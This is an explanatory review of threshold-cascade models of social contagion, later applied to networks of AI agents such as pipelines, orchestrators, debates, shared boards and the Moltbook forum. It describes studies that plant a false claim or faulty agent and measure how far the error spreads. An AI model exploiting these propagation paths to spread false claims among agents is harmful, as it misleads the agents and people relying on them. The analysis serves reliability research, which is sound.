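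Real thresholds probably don't fall into two groups, and Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal worked out what happens when they vary smoothly. If, for large k, the share of individuals with a threshold of 1/k or lower shrinks in proportion to 1/k^α, then R in a dense network is proportional to z^(1−α). A larger α means very low thresholds are rarer. If α is below 1, adding links to a dense enough network always helps the spread, because the number of onward links grows faster than the chance of being tipped falls. If α is above 1, adding links eventually stops the spread, so there is an upper edge provided R exceeds 1 at some z. The easily led group in the example is like the extreme case α = 0, since the share that one neighbour can tip never falls below q.

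At α = 1, the two effects cancel and R settles at a constant, whatever the degree distribution. This happens, for example, when thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum. If the maximum is 0.36, the average threshold is 0.18, as in Watts's example, but R climbs towards 1/0.36, or about 2.8, and the upper edge disappears. If the maximum is 1, as in Granovetter's first crowd, R climbs towards 1 without reaching it. That crowd is therefore on the boundary, which fits how easily changing one person's threshold stopped the riot.

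For a bell curve of thresholds cut off at zero, the limit of R is the height of the curve at zero. A curve centred on 0.18 has a height there of about 0.82 if its standard deviation is 0.10, and about 1.16 if it is 0.12. The window has an upper edge in a network with the first curve but not in one with the second, yet the two curves would be hard to tell apart from a sample of a few dozen thresholds. Whether there is an upper edge depends on the few individuals with thresholds near zero, and a small sample could easily include none of them.

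When α is large, the individuals whom one neighbour can still tip in a dense network are mostly those who happen to have few links. How quickly R falls then depends on how quickly such individuals disappear as links are added, and no longer on the thresholds. Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal derived this for random networks with few short loops, a tiny seed, and thresholds unrelated to degree, but thresholds may well be related to degree. R would be higher than their formula gives if the best-connected individuals were the easiest to tip, and lower if they were the hardest.

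Hackett also repeated Gleeson and Cahalane's simulations with thresholds drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. Some thresholds were negative, so individuals with those thresholds adopted without any exposure and the networks needed no separate seed. With an average threshold of 0.2, about 16% of individuals adopted this way, which is a large seed, and the cascade window had no upper edge at any mean degree up to 10.

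Developers might mix different AI models so that the agents don't all share the same weakness. This would probably also mix their thresholds, and the theory predicts that adding even a small share of low-threshold agents could make a dense system less safe than one built from a single high-threshold model. This would need to be tested by experiment, because the mixture might also reduce the number of agents that initially fail together.

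### One-way and unequal links

*Contagion in financial networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2010) models banks that lend to one another, with one-way links. A bank fails if its losses on loans to failed banks use up its capital, so failure passes from borrower to lender. If a bank spreads its lending evenly over j borrowers, it loses 1/j of its loans when one of them fails, and the ratio of its capital to its loans acts as the threshold.

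Each individual now has two numbers, the j others whose state it sees and the k others who see its state. Both average z over the whole network, since every link has one end of each kind. The chance that a link leads to a given individual is proportional to j, and an individual that adopts can pass the behaviour on to all k of those who see it. With ρ_j for the chance that an individual who sees j others is vulnerable, and p_jk for the share of individuals with both numbers, the condition becomes

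R = Σ j·k·ρ_j·p_jk / z > 1

The factor is k instead of the k − 1 used for two-way links, where one of an adopter's links leads back to the neighbour that tipped it. If j and k are independent and j has a Poisson distribution, the sum at a threshold of 0.18 is z·P(Poisson(z) ≤ 4), which puts the upper edge at a mean degree of about 7.5 instead of 5.8. One-way links therefore widen the window even though everybody sees the same number of others as before.

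The more serious change is that the number of others an individual sees can now differ from the number who see them. In a two-way network, anyone whom many others see must also see many others, which makes them hard to tip. With one-way links, an individual can see few others and still have a large audience. Suppose everyone sees ten others on average. If the two numbers are unrelated, R is about 0.29, far below 1. Now suppose 2% of individuals see only five others but are each seen by 100. They add 5 × 100 × 0.02 / 10 = 1.0 to the sum, and R rises to about 1.2, which is enough to reopen the window.

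Gai and Kapadia found that financial systems tend to be robust yet fragile in Watts's sense. They suggested that the banking system's survival of fairly large shocks before 2007 was a poor guide to how it would withstand later ones.

Links can also differ in strength, as Granovetter's friendships did. Harris and Topaz (2026), in *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades*, model institutions such as banks and police departments, where pressure from colleagues draws people into harmful conduct. Each individual has its own threshold, and each one-way link has its own weight. They test whether a particular network can withstand any group of up to s seeds by adding up the s strongest influences on each member and comparing the total with that member's threshold. If every total is below the threshold, no choice of s seeds can tip anyone. Otherwise, some choice will tip at least one member.

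The test uses the actual network, so it needs no assumptions about size, randomness or loops. It is also very strict, because one extra adopter counts as a failure, although most networks that fail would stop the spread soon afterwards. Under Watts's rule with a threshold of 0.18, a network passes for one seed only if everyone has at least six neighbours, and for three seeds only if everyone has at least 17. Unequal weights make it harder to pass. An individual with twenty equally weighted sources is safe from a single seed, but not if one of those sources carries 30% of the weight. Harris and Topaz point out that members have to respond to one another to coordinate, but the more they respond, the fewer seeds it takes to tip the most exposed of them.

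### Networks of tens to thousands

The equation for x ignores short loops, as R does, so it misses the cluster-hopping that Whitney traced above the theoretical edge. *Single-Seed Cascades on Clustered Networks* (2015) attributes similar discrepancies in networks of about 10,000 individuals to short loops.

In a later paper, Whitney built a model that calculates each step of a cascade in a network of a given size and doesn't assume that the network has no loops. The model and his simulations show that inside the window, one seed is enough to start a cascade at every network size he tested, from 2,500 to 36,000 individuals. Above the window's upper edge, the number of seeds needed grows in proportion to the size of the network. Whitney's figures for this critical mass agree with Gleeson and Cahalane's.

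One of his examples had 4,500 individuals, a threshold of 0.25 and a mean degree of 11.5, about three times the theoretical upper edge of 3.9. The behaviour never took over the network with 200 randomly chosen seeds, did so in perhaps one trial in five with about 215 (4.8% of the network), and always did with 240. The shift from never to always took place within about 10% of the critical number of seeds.

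In this narrow range, a cascade can look finished before it takes off. Whitney started one set of trials with 220 seeds, and the number of new adopters fell at each step until it was close to zero. The spread then ended in about 70% of the trials, but in the other 30% it began to grow again and took over the network, a pattern Whitney called "near death". The decline looked much the same in both groups, so a falling count of new adopters alone doesn't prove that a spread is over.

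His networks were all much larger than a typical team of a few dozen. For small groups, working directly from the thresholds is more useful than calculating R. Each member of a group of n has at most n − 1 neighbours, so with a threshold of 0.18 everyone in a group of six is vulnerable, even if all of them see one another. Adding links cannot make such a group safe, because it is too small to reach the window's upper edge. Tipping the rest of a fully linked group takes two seeds in a group of seven and nine in a group of 50.

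A single seed is also a large share of a small group. In a group of 50 it is 2%, and under Gleeson and Cahalane's equation a random seed of 2% tips a very large network even at a mean degree of 12. That result does not carry over to the group of 50, because the large network has many seeds scattered at random, so some individuals have two of them as neighbours. With one seed, nobody does. At a mean degree of 12, usually at most one individual or so in the group has five neighbours or fewer, which is few enough for one seed to tip them, so most single seeds would do nothing. Whether a particular seed has an effect depends on exactly who is linked to whom, and in a group this small it is easy to simulate each possible seed on the actual network.

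### Adoption that wears off

Lelarge's reversible version, in which an individual gives up the behaviour only when too few of its neighbours have it, did not move the window. *Phase Boundary of a Stochastic Watts-Threshold SIS Model on Random Networks* (Beji, Arfaoui and BenMiled, 2026) studies individuals who give up the behaviour after a fixed time, whatever their neighbours do, and can then adopt it again. Diseases without lasting immunity behave this way, and an AI agent whose session ends and which later reads the same messages afresh is a similar case.

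At each step of their model, every adopter tries to pass the behaviour to each neighbour that has not adopted, and each attempt succeeds with a fixed probability. An individual adopts if the fraction of its neighbours whose attempts succeed in that step reaches its threshold. It then keeps the behaviour for two to six steps, depending on the run. The two networks, one random and one with hubs, each had 50,000 individuals and a mean degree of 100. Each run began with 1% of individuals as seeds, to test whether the behaviour would die out or persist.

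Across more than 180,000 runs, raising the threshold by only 0.005 to 0.008 took the behaviour from dying out in 10% of runs to dying out in 90%. The first step shows why. With 1% of individuals seeded, someone with 100 neighbours sees one adopter on average. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, the chance of at least two successes is about 23%, at least three about 6%, at least four about 1.3% and at least five about 0.2%. Each extra adopter required cuts the number of recruits by a factor of about four to six, so a slightly higher threshold turns growth into decline.

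When Beji and colleagues compared typical changes in each parameter, the threshold mattered five to nine times as much as the probability of success and 12 to 14 times as much as how long adoption lasts. Keeping the behaviour for six steps instead of two raised the highest threshold at which it could persist by only 15 to 25%. If AI agents behaved this way, restarting them more often would do less to stop a spread than making them slightly harder to persuade. The comparison holds only for the ranges they tested, and they advise against extending it.

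The network with hubs sustained the behaviour at thresholds 0.003 to 0.005 higher than the random network did. Watts found the opposite, that unequal degrees protect against random shocks, but he used a single seed and much sparser networks. A 1% seed contains hundreds of individuals, some of whom are likely to be hubs or to have hubs as neighbours.

Beji and colleagues used one mean degree (z = 100), one network of each kind and one seed size. Their results show where persistence ends at that mean degree, but not whether the window's edges in z shift when adoption wears off. They expect the persistence boundary to move with seed size, and leave testing this and mixed thresholds to later work.

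## Centola and Macy, 2007 to 2025: behaviour that needs several exposures

R counts only individuals that one adopting neighbour can tip. If everybody needs at least two adopting neighbours, R is zero at every mean degree, and a single seed can't start a global cascade in a large random network. Yet people do take up costly or risky behaviour that one friend's example would not persuade them to try. Centola and Macy found that such behaviour spreads best where people have neighbours in common.

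Centola and Macy were answering Granovetter's 1973 claim that weak ties help to spread "whatever is to be diffused". Acquaintances often know people whom one's close friends don't, so they bring in news from elsewhere. Watts and Steven Strogatz later showed that a few random links let a disease cross a highly clustered network almost as fast as it would cross a random network. Centola and Macy accepted both results for news and disease, but disagreed that they apply to everything that spreads.

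### Why one exposure may not be enough

Centola and Macy gave four reasons why someone might wait for several others to adopt a behaviour first. The first is strategic complementarity, where adopting becomes more worthwhile as more people do it. Early supporters of a strike, for example, stand to lose the most. The second is credibility. Doctors were reluctant to use medical innovations until they saw colleagues using them. The third is legitimacy. Bystanders more readily accept a protest movement when several close friends take part, and people who adopt an odd fashion early risk being outcasts until enough others join them. The fourth is emotional contagion, where excitement builds in a crowd as people respond to one another.

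Of these mechanisms, only credibility depends on where the adopters got the behaviour. Two colleagues who each tested a new drug are better evidence than one, but two who heard about it from the same salesman are not much better than one. Centola and Macy wrote of "independent affirmation", but their model counts every adopter equally, and in a tightly knit group the second adopter has often just followed the first. Similarly, two AI agents that repeat a claim may both have read it in the same file. Another agent would treat this as confirmation if it counted the agents repeating the claim without tracing the claim to its origin.

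### One rewired link on a ring

Suppose 1,000 individuals stand in a circle, numbered from 1 to 1,000. Each is linked to the two nearest individuals on each side, so the neighbours of individual 10 are 8, 9, 11 and 12. Each adopts a behaviour once two of its neighbours have. Individuals 1 and 2 are the seeds, which have adopted it from the start.

At the first step, individuals 3 and 1,000, on either side of the seeds, each see both seeds and adopt. Individual 4 sees only one adopter, individual 2, so it adopts a step later, after individual 3. The behaviour moves one place per step in each direction, and everyone has adopted after 499 steps. If one adopter were enough, the behaviour would move two places per step in each direction and reach everyone in 250 steps.

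If individual 5's link to 6 is replaced with a long tie to 500, 5 still adopts at the third step. But 6 now sees only one adopter (4), and 7 also sees only one (5), so the spread in that direction stops. 500 also sees only one adopter, so it does not adopt yet. The behaviour has to travel all the way round in the other direction, and 6 is the last to adopt, at step 993.

| Links | Steps if one adopter is enough | Steps if two adopters are needed |
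|---|---|---|
| Unchanged ring | 250 | 499 |
| 5–6 replaced by 5–500 | 127 | 993 |
| 998–997 also replaced by 998–750 | 126 | stops at 8 individuals |

The same long tie halves the time a simple contagion takes to spread but doubles the time for this complex contagion. Rewiring a second link, on the other side of the seeds, stops the spread after eight individuals, even though the network is still connected and the two long ties have made distances across it much shorter.

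Centola and Macy explain the difference by the width of bridges, which is the number of links that join one neighbourhood to the next. Individual 10 and its neighbours are 8 to 12, and individual 13 and its neighbours are 11 to 15. The two groups share 11 and 12, which have three links to the rest of the second group: 11–13, 12–13 and 12–14. The first two links tip 13, and then 13 and the remaining link tip 14. A shortcut across the ring also needs three links. Two long ties to individual 500 would tip it, but its neighbours would each see just one adopter. A third long tie, to 501, would tip 501 too, and the pair could then act like new seeds. Three random links are very unlikely to end up so close together.

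A behaviour that needs *a* adopters requires a bridge of at least a(a + 1)/2 links, and a ring where everyone has z neighbours provides z(z + 2)/8. With four neighbours and two adopters needed, both numbers are three, so the ring has no spare links. With ten neighbours and two adopters needed, the bridge has 15 links, and up to 12 could be removed if the right three stay. (Centola and Macy give the share of spare links as 75%, but their formula gives 80%.) A behaviour that needs more than half of an individual's neighbours can't spread around any such ring.

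### How much random rewiring stops the spread

A ring is easy to cut because the behaviour cannot go round a gap. Centola and Macy therefore also simulated a square grid of 40,000 individuals, where everyone has eight neighbours and the behaviour can go round a missing link. When individuals needed several adopting neighbours before they adopted, the simulation started with one individual and all its neighbours as adopters. Centola and Macy then rewired a growing share of the links at random, keeping everyone's number of neighbours the same.

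| Adopters needed, out of 8 neighbours | Effect of rewiring | Share of random links above which the spread fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | faster throughout | none |
| 2 | none at first, then faster, then slower | about 10% |
| 3 | as for 2, but over a narrower range | about 3% |

The share of runs in which the behaviour spread completely fell from nearly all to nearly none within a small range of rewiring. In every run the behaviour reached either at least 99% of the grid or less than 1%, so there were no medium-sized cascades that could have served as a warning. The same is true near the dense edge of Watts's cascade window.

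Centola and Macy also found in these simulations that long ties can help complex contagions spread. In a grid of 240,000 individuals with 48 neighbours each, some rewiring sped up the spread of behaviour that required contact with two to about 16 adopters. Above that, random links only hindered the spread, and above 19 the behaviour could not spread even on the intact grid. Random links helped when the grid had enough spare local links to lose a few.

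Hubs made the spread more fragile. In a network where most individuals had fewer than five neighbours and a few had more than 100, behaviour that needed two adopters almost stopped spreading once 0.1% of links were random. On the grid, this took 10%. Most individuals had hardly any spare links to one another, and one adopting hub was not enough to make them adopt. Centola and Macy cite a more technical paper from the same year, by Centola, Víctor Eguíluz and Macy, on the need for wide bridges even in networks with hubs. They also tried making long ties count half as much as local ones, as advice from an acquaintance might. Behaviour that needed only one local adopter then spread much like behaviour that needed two.

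A bridge is wide when several links run between the same two groups, so it doesn't have to be local. *Complex contagions* (2022), a chapter on the website of Centola's research group, points out that groups of peers on sites such as Facebook form wide bridges between distant places.

### Centola's online experiment

Real networks make this hard to test, because people who share friends usually also live near and resemble each other. Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, avoided the problem by building the networks himself. He recruited 1,528 people from health websites and placed them in networks where each person's neighbours were called "health buddies". Participants could not choose or contact their buddies, but they received an email whenever a buddy registered for an online health forum, the behaviour he studied. Nobody outside the experiment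 could join the forum or knew of it, so the emails were the only encouragement anyone received.

Each of six three-week trials had two networks of the same size, in which everyone had the same number of buddies. In one network, a person's buddies were often buddies of each other, and in the other Centola had rewired the links at random. One trial used networks of 98 people with six buddies each, three used 128 people with six, and two used 144 people with eight. That makes 1,540 places, 12 more than there were participants, so the seed in each of the 12 networks was presumably an artificial profile.

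On average, 53.77% of people in the clustered networks joined the forum, compared with 38.26% in the random ones. The behaviour also spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks, which gained roughly one new member an hour, compared with one every four hours in the random networks. Both differences were statistically significant (P < 0.01).

The individual records suggest why. People were more likely to join after a second email than after only one (P < 0.001), and a third added a smaller increase (P < 0.05). Further emails had no significant effect, but few people received that many. Fewer than 15% of people who joined after one email returned to the forum, compared with more than 30% after two and 40% after three.

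Centola pointed out that joining a website is much easier than dieting or getting vaccinated, and he expected harder behaviour to depend even more on clustering. His results also show that people did not all need two emails before joining. The seed sent each of its buddies a single email, so if everyone had needed two, nobody would have joined in any of the 12 networks. More than a third joined in the random networks, where a second email was much less likely to come soon after the first. One exposure was often enough, and further exposures made people more likely to join.

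### Occasional adoption after one exposure

*Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (Eckles, Mossel and colleagues, 2018) cites Centola's experiment as one of several in which many people adopt after a single exposure. In the studies it reviews, each adopting neighbour beyond the first raised the rate of adoption by less than a factor of five. Under a strict threshold of two, nobody with only one adopting neighbour would adopt, so the second would raise the rate by an infinite factor.

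They therefore made one change to the ring model. An individual with two adopting neighbours still adopts for certain, but one with a single adopting neighbour now has a small chance q of adopting at each step. They compared the ring above with a network that keeps only the link to the nearest individual on each side and makes the rest random. In both networks, individuals have four neighbours on average.

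On the ring, the behaviour takes about n/2 steps to reach all n individuals. On the half-random network, the time is provably roughly proportional to √n/q, apart from a slowly growing factor, where q is the chance of adopting after one exposure. For large n, the half-random network is therefore faster if q is large compared with 1/√n, which is 0.001 for a million individuals. In simulations with 1,000 individuals, it was faster once q exceeded 0.0074.

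The reason is similar to that in the birthday problem, where a group of only 23 people has an even chance of including two with the same birthday. At first the behaviour spreads slowly along the ring, because each step depends on a chance adoption. Once a stretch of about √n individuals has adopted, they have so many random links that two of them probably lead to the same distant individual. That individual is certain to adopt, and the behaviour then spreads slowly from there too.

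Eckles and colleagues also proved that random links speed up the spread when nobody ever adopts after one exposure, as long as the local links stay intact. If each individual keeps its four neighbours on the ring and gains some random links, the time to spread grows roughly as n^(2/3) instead of n. This exponent fits the need for a bridge of three links. A lone distant adopter can't pass the behaviour on, so three random links have to land close together. When L individuals have adopted, the number of times this happens grows roughly as L³/n². It reaches one when L is about n^(2/3), which is 100 for a ring of 1,000 and 10,000 for a ring of a million.

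Eckles and colleagues agree with Centola and Macy that light rewiring slows the spread. If fewer than about √n links are rewired, the gaps slow the local spread and there are too few long ties to make up for it. This slowdown appeared when adoption after one exposure could happen only along nearest-neighbour links, but not in simulations where it could happen along any link. In a footnote, they also say that one rewired link prevents the behaviour from spreading through the whole ring, but as the table above shows, a single gap only delays it, because the behaviour arrives from the other side.

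Simulations on real social networks gave similar results. The networks came from 175 Chinese, 17 Ugandan and 77 Indian villages and from Facebook friendships at 40 American colleges. The simulated behaviour started from two neighbouring seeds, and an individual with one adopting neighbour had a 5% chance of adopting. Rewiring 10% of links at random reduced the average time to reach 90% of people in every set of networks. The behaviour also spread faster with 10% more links added at random than with 10% more between people who already shared a neighbour. In the Chinese villages, this was true even when the links between people who shared a neighbour were increased by 25%. Lowering the 5% chance to 0.1% or using a fractional threshold of one half did not change the direction of the effect.

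*Nature Human Behaviour* published the paper in 2024 with a summary titled *Long ties across networks accelerate the spread of social contagions*. That title is broader than the evidence, since most of the results concern how long a behaviour takes to reach nearly everyone in models where adopters never abandon it.

Centola and Macy had also tried a smooth threshold, with some chance of adopting below it, and found that rewiring still slowed the spread and eventually stopped it. They attributed this to individuals in their version being able to drop the behaviour, which they were more likely to do when the threshold was high. A lone adopter at the end of a long tie has little support, so it may well drop the behaviour before it persuades anyone. This may not be the whole explanation, because random links still sped up the spread when Eckles and colleagues let adopters stop influencing others.

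### Reach against reinforcement

Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, describe a trade-off between reach, where links to strangers expose new people to a behaviour, and reinforcement, where links within a group give people who have already been exposed a second reason to adopt it. A simple model, which is not theirs, shows when each kind of link spreads the behaviour better.

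Suppose the first adopting neighbour has a single attempt to persuade an individual and succeeds with probability p, while a second adopting neighbour always succeeds. On the ring with four neighbours and two neighbouring seeds, everyone adopts whatever p is. In a random network where everyone has exactly four neighbours, each new adopter has three others to persuade, so R, the average number it persuades, is 3p. If p is below 1/3, the spread from a small seed dies out in the random network, and the behaviour reaches more people in the clustered one. If p is above 1/3, the behaviour can also take over the random network, and does so much faster because the number of new adopters grows at each step instead of staying at two. With k neighbours the threshold is p = 1/(k − 1), which is 1/5 for six neighbours and 1/9 for ten, so clustering has an advantage over a smaller range of p when individuals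 have more neighbours.

That advantage also depends on the second exposure being very persuasive. If p is 0.2 and a second adopter persuades only 90% of those who resisted the first, the behaviour on the ring usually spreads to about a dozen individuals on each side of the seeds before two in a row refuse and it stops. That is nearly everyone on a ring of 30 but a negligible share of a ring of 10,000, though still more than the three or so individuals that the same seeds would persuade in a random network.

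The experiment's conditions help reconcile its results with the theory of Eckles and colleagues. Centola's participants got one email per buddy, in networks of no more than 144 people, and he measured how many joined within three weeks. In the model of Eckles and colleagues, an individual with one adopting neighbour gets a new chance to adopt at every step, so even if the probability at each step is tiny, the individual eventually adopts, and the probability affects only how soon.

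AI agents could resemble either case, depending on how developers build them. An agent that reads each message once and discards it has one chance to adopt per message, and clustered links may matter a great deal. An agent that rereads a message board before every action has a new chance each time, so an adoption probability that looks negligible in a single test can add up. At 1% per reading, 100 readings give a 63% chance of adoption if the readings are independent.

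### Which routes a complex contagion can take

The number of links between two individuals is a poor measure of how far apart they are for this kind of behaviour. On the rewired ring, individuals 5 and 500 are neighbours, but 500 adopts almost 500 steps after 5. Guilbeault and Centola proposed a better measure in 2021, the complex path, a chain of bridges each wide enough for the behaviour to cross. Complex paths depend on the thresholds as well as the links, so the same network can have different paths for different behaviours.

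Tschofenig and Guilbeault (2025), in *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion*, found that most of these paths work in only one direction, even when every link runs both ways. For example, suppose that everyone adopts after two neighbours have, and that three links join team A to team B: A1–B1, A2–B1 and A3–B2. B1 and B2 are also neighbours. If all of team A has adopted, B1 sees two adopters and adopts, and then B2 sees A3 and B1 and adopts too. If all of team B has adopted instead, A1, A2 and A3 each see only one adopter, so none of them adopts. If A1 and A2 are neighbours, moving the last link from A3 to A2 would let the behaviour spread in both directions.

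They simulate the spread from a large sample of seed sets, since trying every possible set is not feasible in a large network. They then rank the links and individuals by how much they contribute to adoption across all the runs. The share of paths that were one-way rose with the number of adopters required, both in simulations and in their proofs. It also rose with the length of the ties that could carry the behaviour. The finding held when they allowed occasional adoption below the threshold, as Eckles and colleagues do.

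Simple contagions spread across wide bridges mainly from the well-connected core of a network to its edge. As the required number of adopters rose, the main direction reversed. The reversal makes sense if the threshold is a count of adopters, such as two, because a hub with 100 neighbours will soon see two adopters, while a peripheral individual with three neighbours may see only the hub. If the threshold is a fraction of neighbours, the hub's many neighbours that have not adopted also matter, and Centola and Macy expected this to make hubs slow to follow.

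Behaviour that needs several exposures can spread between two teams of linked AI agents in only one direction, even when API calls run both ways. In the example above, it can pass from team A to team B but not back, so a developer who tested only from B to A could wrongly assume that both directions were safe. Each direction needs its own test, and the result for one behaviour may not hold for another with a different threshold.

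### Vulnerable individuals and those who need two adopters

Watts's model and Centola and Macy's both use thresholds. In Watts's model, the behaviour is a simple contagion for vulnerable individuals and a complex one for stable individuals, so a global cascade usually begins as a simple contagion and continues as a complex one.

On the grids of Centola and Macy, no individuals are vulnerable once the behaviour needs two adopters, so a cascade has only the later stage. It can start only because the seeds are next to each other, and it continues because adjacent individuals share neighbours. Watts's derivation excludes this overlap by assuming that the network has almost no short loops. Watts also varied the number of links per individual, whereas Centola and Macy fixed that number and varied where the links go.

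The two models can therefore give different answers about whether a network is safe. At a threshold of 0.25, Watts's condition puts the upper edge of the window for a Poisson network at a mean degree of 3.86, so a network with a mean degree of 8 should be well outside it. On the grid, where each individual has eight neighbours, the same threshold means that an individual adopts once two neighbours have, and a group of nine neighbouring seeds spread the behaviour to almost all 40,000 individuals. The same group failed once more than about 10% of the links were random. Dense links protect a random network against a single seed, but in a clustered network, a group of agents that work closely together and go wrong together may still be able to start a cascade.

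Centola and Macy's model behaves more like Watts's when thresholds vary among individuals. When they varied the thresholds in a network where each individual had 48 neighbours, behaviour that typically needed two adopters spread like a simple contagion with surprisingly few vulnerable individuals, meaning those who adopt after a single neighbour does. Watts's condition gives a similar answer for a random network where everyone has exactly 48 neighbours. Each new adopter has 47 other neighbours to persuade, so R exceeds 1 if more than one individual in 47, or about 2%, is vulnerable.

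The small probability in the model of Eckles and colleagues has the same effect on R. At the start of a spread, only f(1,k) matters, the chance that an individual adopts when one of its k neighbours has. A value of 2% could mean that 2% of individuals always follow a single neighbour, or that every individual follows one 2% of the time. The two cases differ later, because repeated exposure to the same adopter persuades nobody new in the first case but eventually persuades everyone in the second. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to expose each agent to a single adopter many times.

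## How AI agents are wired together, and what each shape does to a cascade

The cascade condition applies to random networks, and Centola and Macy worked with rings and grids. Systems of AI agents rarely look like any of these. A developer usually decides in advance which agent will read whose output, and the resulting network tends to take one of a few shapes.

The table shows how many adopters it takes to tip an agent in each shape at Watts's example threshold of 0.18. Real agents may follow a different rule, so the table shows only the effect the wiring would have under this threshold rule.

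| Arrangement | Agents that each one reads | Adopters needed to tip it | Difference from a random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way pipeline | 1, the previous stage | 1 | links run one way and never branch |
| Orchestrator with 20 workers | orchestrator 20, worker 1 | orchestrator 4, worker 1 | one hub has every link |
| Debate among 5 peers | 4 | 1 | all neighbours are neighbours of each other |
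| Board that 100 agents read in full | 99 | 18 | the same, on a larger scale |
| Shared file with one current entry | 1, whoever wrote last | 1 | any writer can become everyone's only source |
| Moltbook, an open forum | from none to thousands | from 1 to over 600 | one-way links, hubs, short loops and group threads together |

### Pipelines

In a pipeline, each agent works on the output of the one before it. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested six systems, including MetaGPT, which copies the procedures of a software company. MetaGPT's five agents share the work, and a test engineer produces the final result.

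An agent with a single source is vulnerable at any threshold, because once that source has adopted, 100% of its sources have. This is true of a pipeline of any length, so there is no upper edge beyond which a pipeline becomes safe. Each stage also has only one reader, so the version of R for one-way links is exactly 1. An error passes to every later stage without multiplying, and it never reaches an earlier one.

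Real handovers sometimes stop an error. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one false claim in systems of several shapes and estimated the chance that an agent relying on the claim leads another agent reading its output to rely on it too. In a layered chain, the estimate was 0.92 per round. At that rate, an error in the first of five stages has about a 72% chance of reaching the last in a single pass.

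Pipelines also add errors of their own. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a small experiment in which GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles and answered ten factual questions about each article after every rewrite. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, an average loss of roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers per rewrite. No seed was needed, since each stage made new mistakes and inherited the old ones. Newer models would probably lose less per step, but the losses would still compound.

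### Orchestrators and workers

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with four ways of arranging a team. In the centralised arrangement, an orchestrator directs several rounds of work by agents that don't message one another.

Suppose such an orchestrator has 20 workers and a threshold of 0.18. Three faulty workers are 15% of what it reads, so their error spreads no further. Four are 20%, so the orchestrator adopts the error, and the other 16 workers follow at the next step because each reads only the orchestrator. An error that starts in the orchestrator reaches every worker at once. Hubs matter for the same reason to anyone trying to change a convention.

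The orchestrator's protection disappears in small teams. With five workers or fewer, one worker supplies at least 20% of what the orchestrator reads. The teams in Kim and colleagues' main comparison had at most four agents, so at this threshold a single faulty worker could have tipped any orchestrator in it.

Counting workers can also overstate how well a large team is protected, because workers often do different jobs. In one financial task, the orchestrator gave regulatory news to one agent, company filings to a second and the effect on operations to a third. If the second agent misreads a filing, no other agent has read it, so one adopter is enough for the orchestrator to adopt the error too. The orchestrator's effective degree is the number of agents that report on the same question, which can be much lower than the total number that report.

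Workers that do the same job protect the orchestrator only if their mistakes are fairly independent. Suppose each of 20 workers has a 5% chance of making a particular error, and the orchestrator adopts the error when four or more workers make it. If the workers err independently, this happens in about 1.6% of runs. If they all run the same model on the same misleading document, and so err together or not at all, it happens in 5% of runs.

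### Debate among peers

In a debate, every agent reads every other, usually for several rounds. Kim and colleagues call this arrangement decentralised. The smallest case is a pair of agents. In Camel, which Huang and colleagues tested, one agent repeatedly refines the other's output.

A group of debaters is a small version of Granovetter's square, and at a threshold of 0.18 one adopter can tip everybody if the group has no more than six members. But threshold models track only one behaviour, while in a debate the right answer can also spread along the same links as the wrong one. An agent may need only one source to accept a false figure, then drop it when a single colleague redoes the sum. The thresholds in the table don't account for such corrections.

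### Boards and shared files

A board that 100 agents read in full links every agent to every other. At a threshold of 0.18, 18 agents must have adopted before a 19th does, and the remaining 81 then all follow. A later section examines a real example, the board on which OpenAI's agents exchanged messages in July 2026.

The figure of 18 holds only if agents read everything and can see who has not adopted. If each agent reads only the ten latest messages, all from different agents, two adopters among those ten are enough, however many agents use the board. A board also shows who posted a claim, but not who read it and thought it wrong. If only adopters write about the claim, an agent that responds to the fraction of messages in favour sees 100%, so silent non-adopters would not hold back the spread.

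Unlike a board, a shared file often has one current entry. An agent that looks up a server address in a common notes file reads whatever the last writer put there, so it has one source even if a thousand agents can edit the file. A single wrong entry can then tip every reader until somebody corrects it. Keeping earlier entries visible would let readers compare them with the current one.

### Moltbook

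Moltbook is a forum launched on 28 January 2026 where AI agents post, comment and vote while humans are supposed only to watch. No developer decided who would read whom. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,040 posts and 192,410 comments from the forum's first 12 days and draws a link whenever one agent commented on another's post. The commenter has presumably read the post, so influence can run from author to commenter.

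The 14,067 agents in this network commented on posts by about 7.7 others on average, but the most active commented on posts by 3,473. The agent with the most commenters had 423. Only about 1% of links were reciprocated.

Two popular accounts show why the direction of links matters. One drew comments from 423 agents and commented on posts by 401, while the other drew comments from 288 and commented on posts by 12. If those comments showed everything the two accounts read, then at a threshold of 0.18 the first would adopt once 73 of the agents it read had adopted, and the second once three had. An account like the second can reopen a closed cascade window.

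Comments don't show everything the agents read. Price and colleagues also linked agents that had posted in the same "submolt", Moltbook's name for a topic forum. Since a large share of them posted in one general forum, this gave roughly 32 million links among 10,191 agents, or about 6,300 neighbours each. The platform's mean degree is therefore 7.7 if links are based on comments and 6,300 if they are based on shared submolts. At a threshold of 0.18, a typical agent would adopt after two neighbours had in the first network, but only after more than 1,100 had in the second. Both figures are probably wrong, because an agent reads more than it answers and less than everything in its forum. Finding the true number would require logs of what each agent had in its context when it acted.

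Moltbook's interface returned at most 100 comments per post and no replies to comments, so the busiest threads are incomplete in the data. Price and colleagues also could not tell whether an account belonged to an agent or a person.

Other samples differ, partly because of such choices. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) builds its network from replies and finds that 19.7% of links are reciprocated, still below the 30–70% found in some human online networks. The average agent replied to 11.7 others, but the median agent replied to only one. A few very active agents did most of the replying, and at least half of the agents have no more than one known source.

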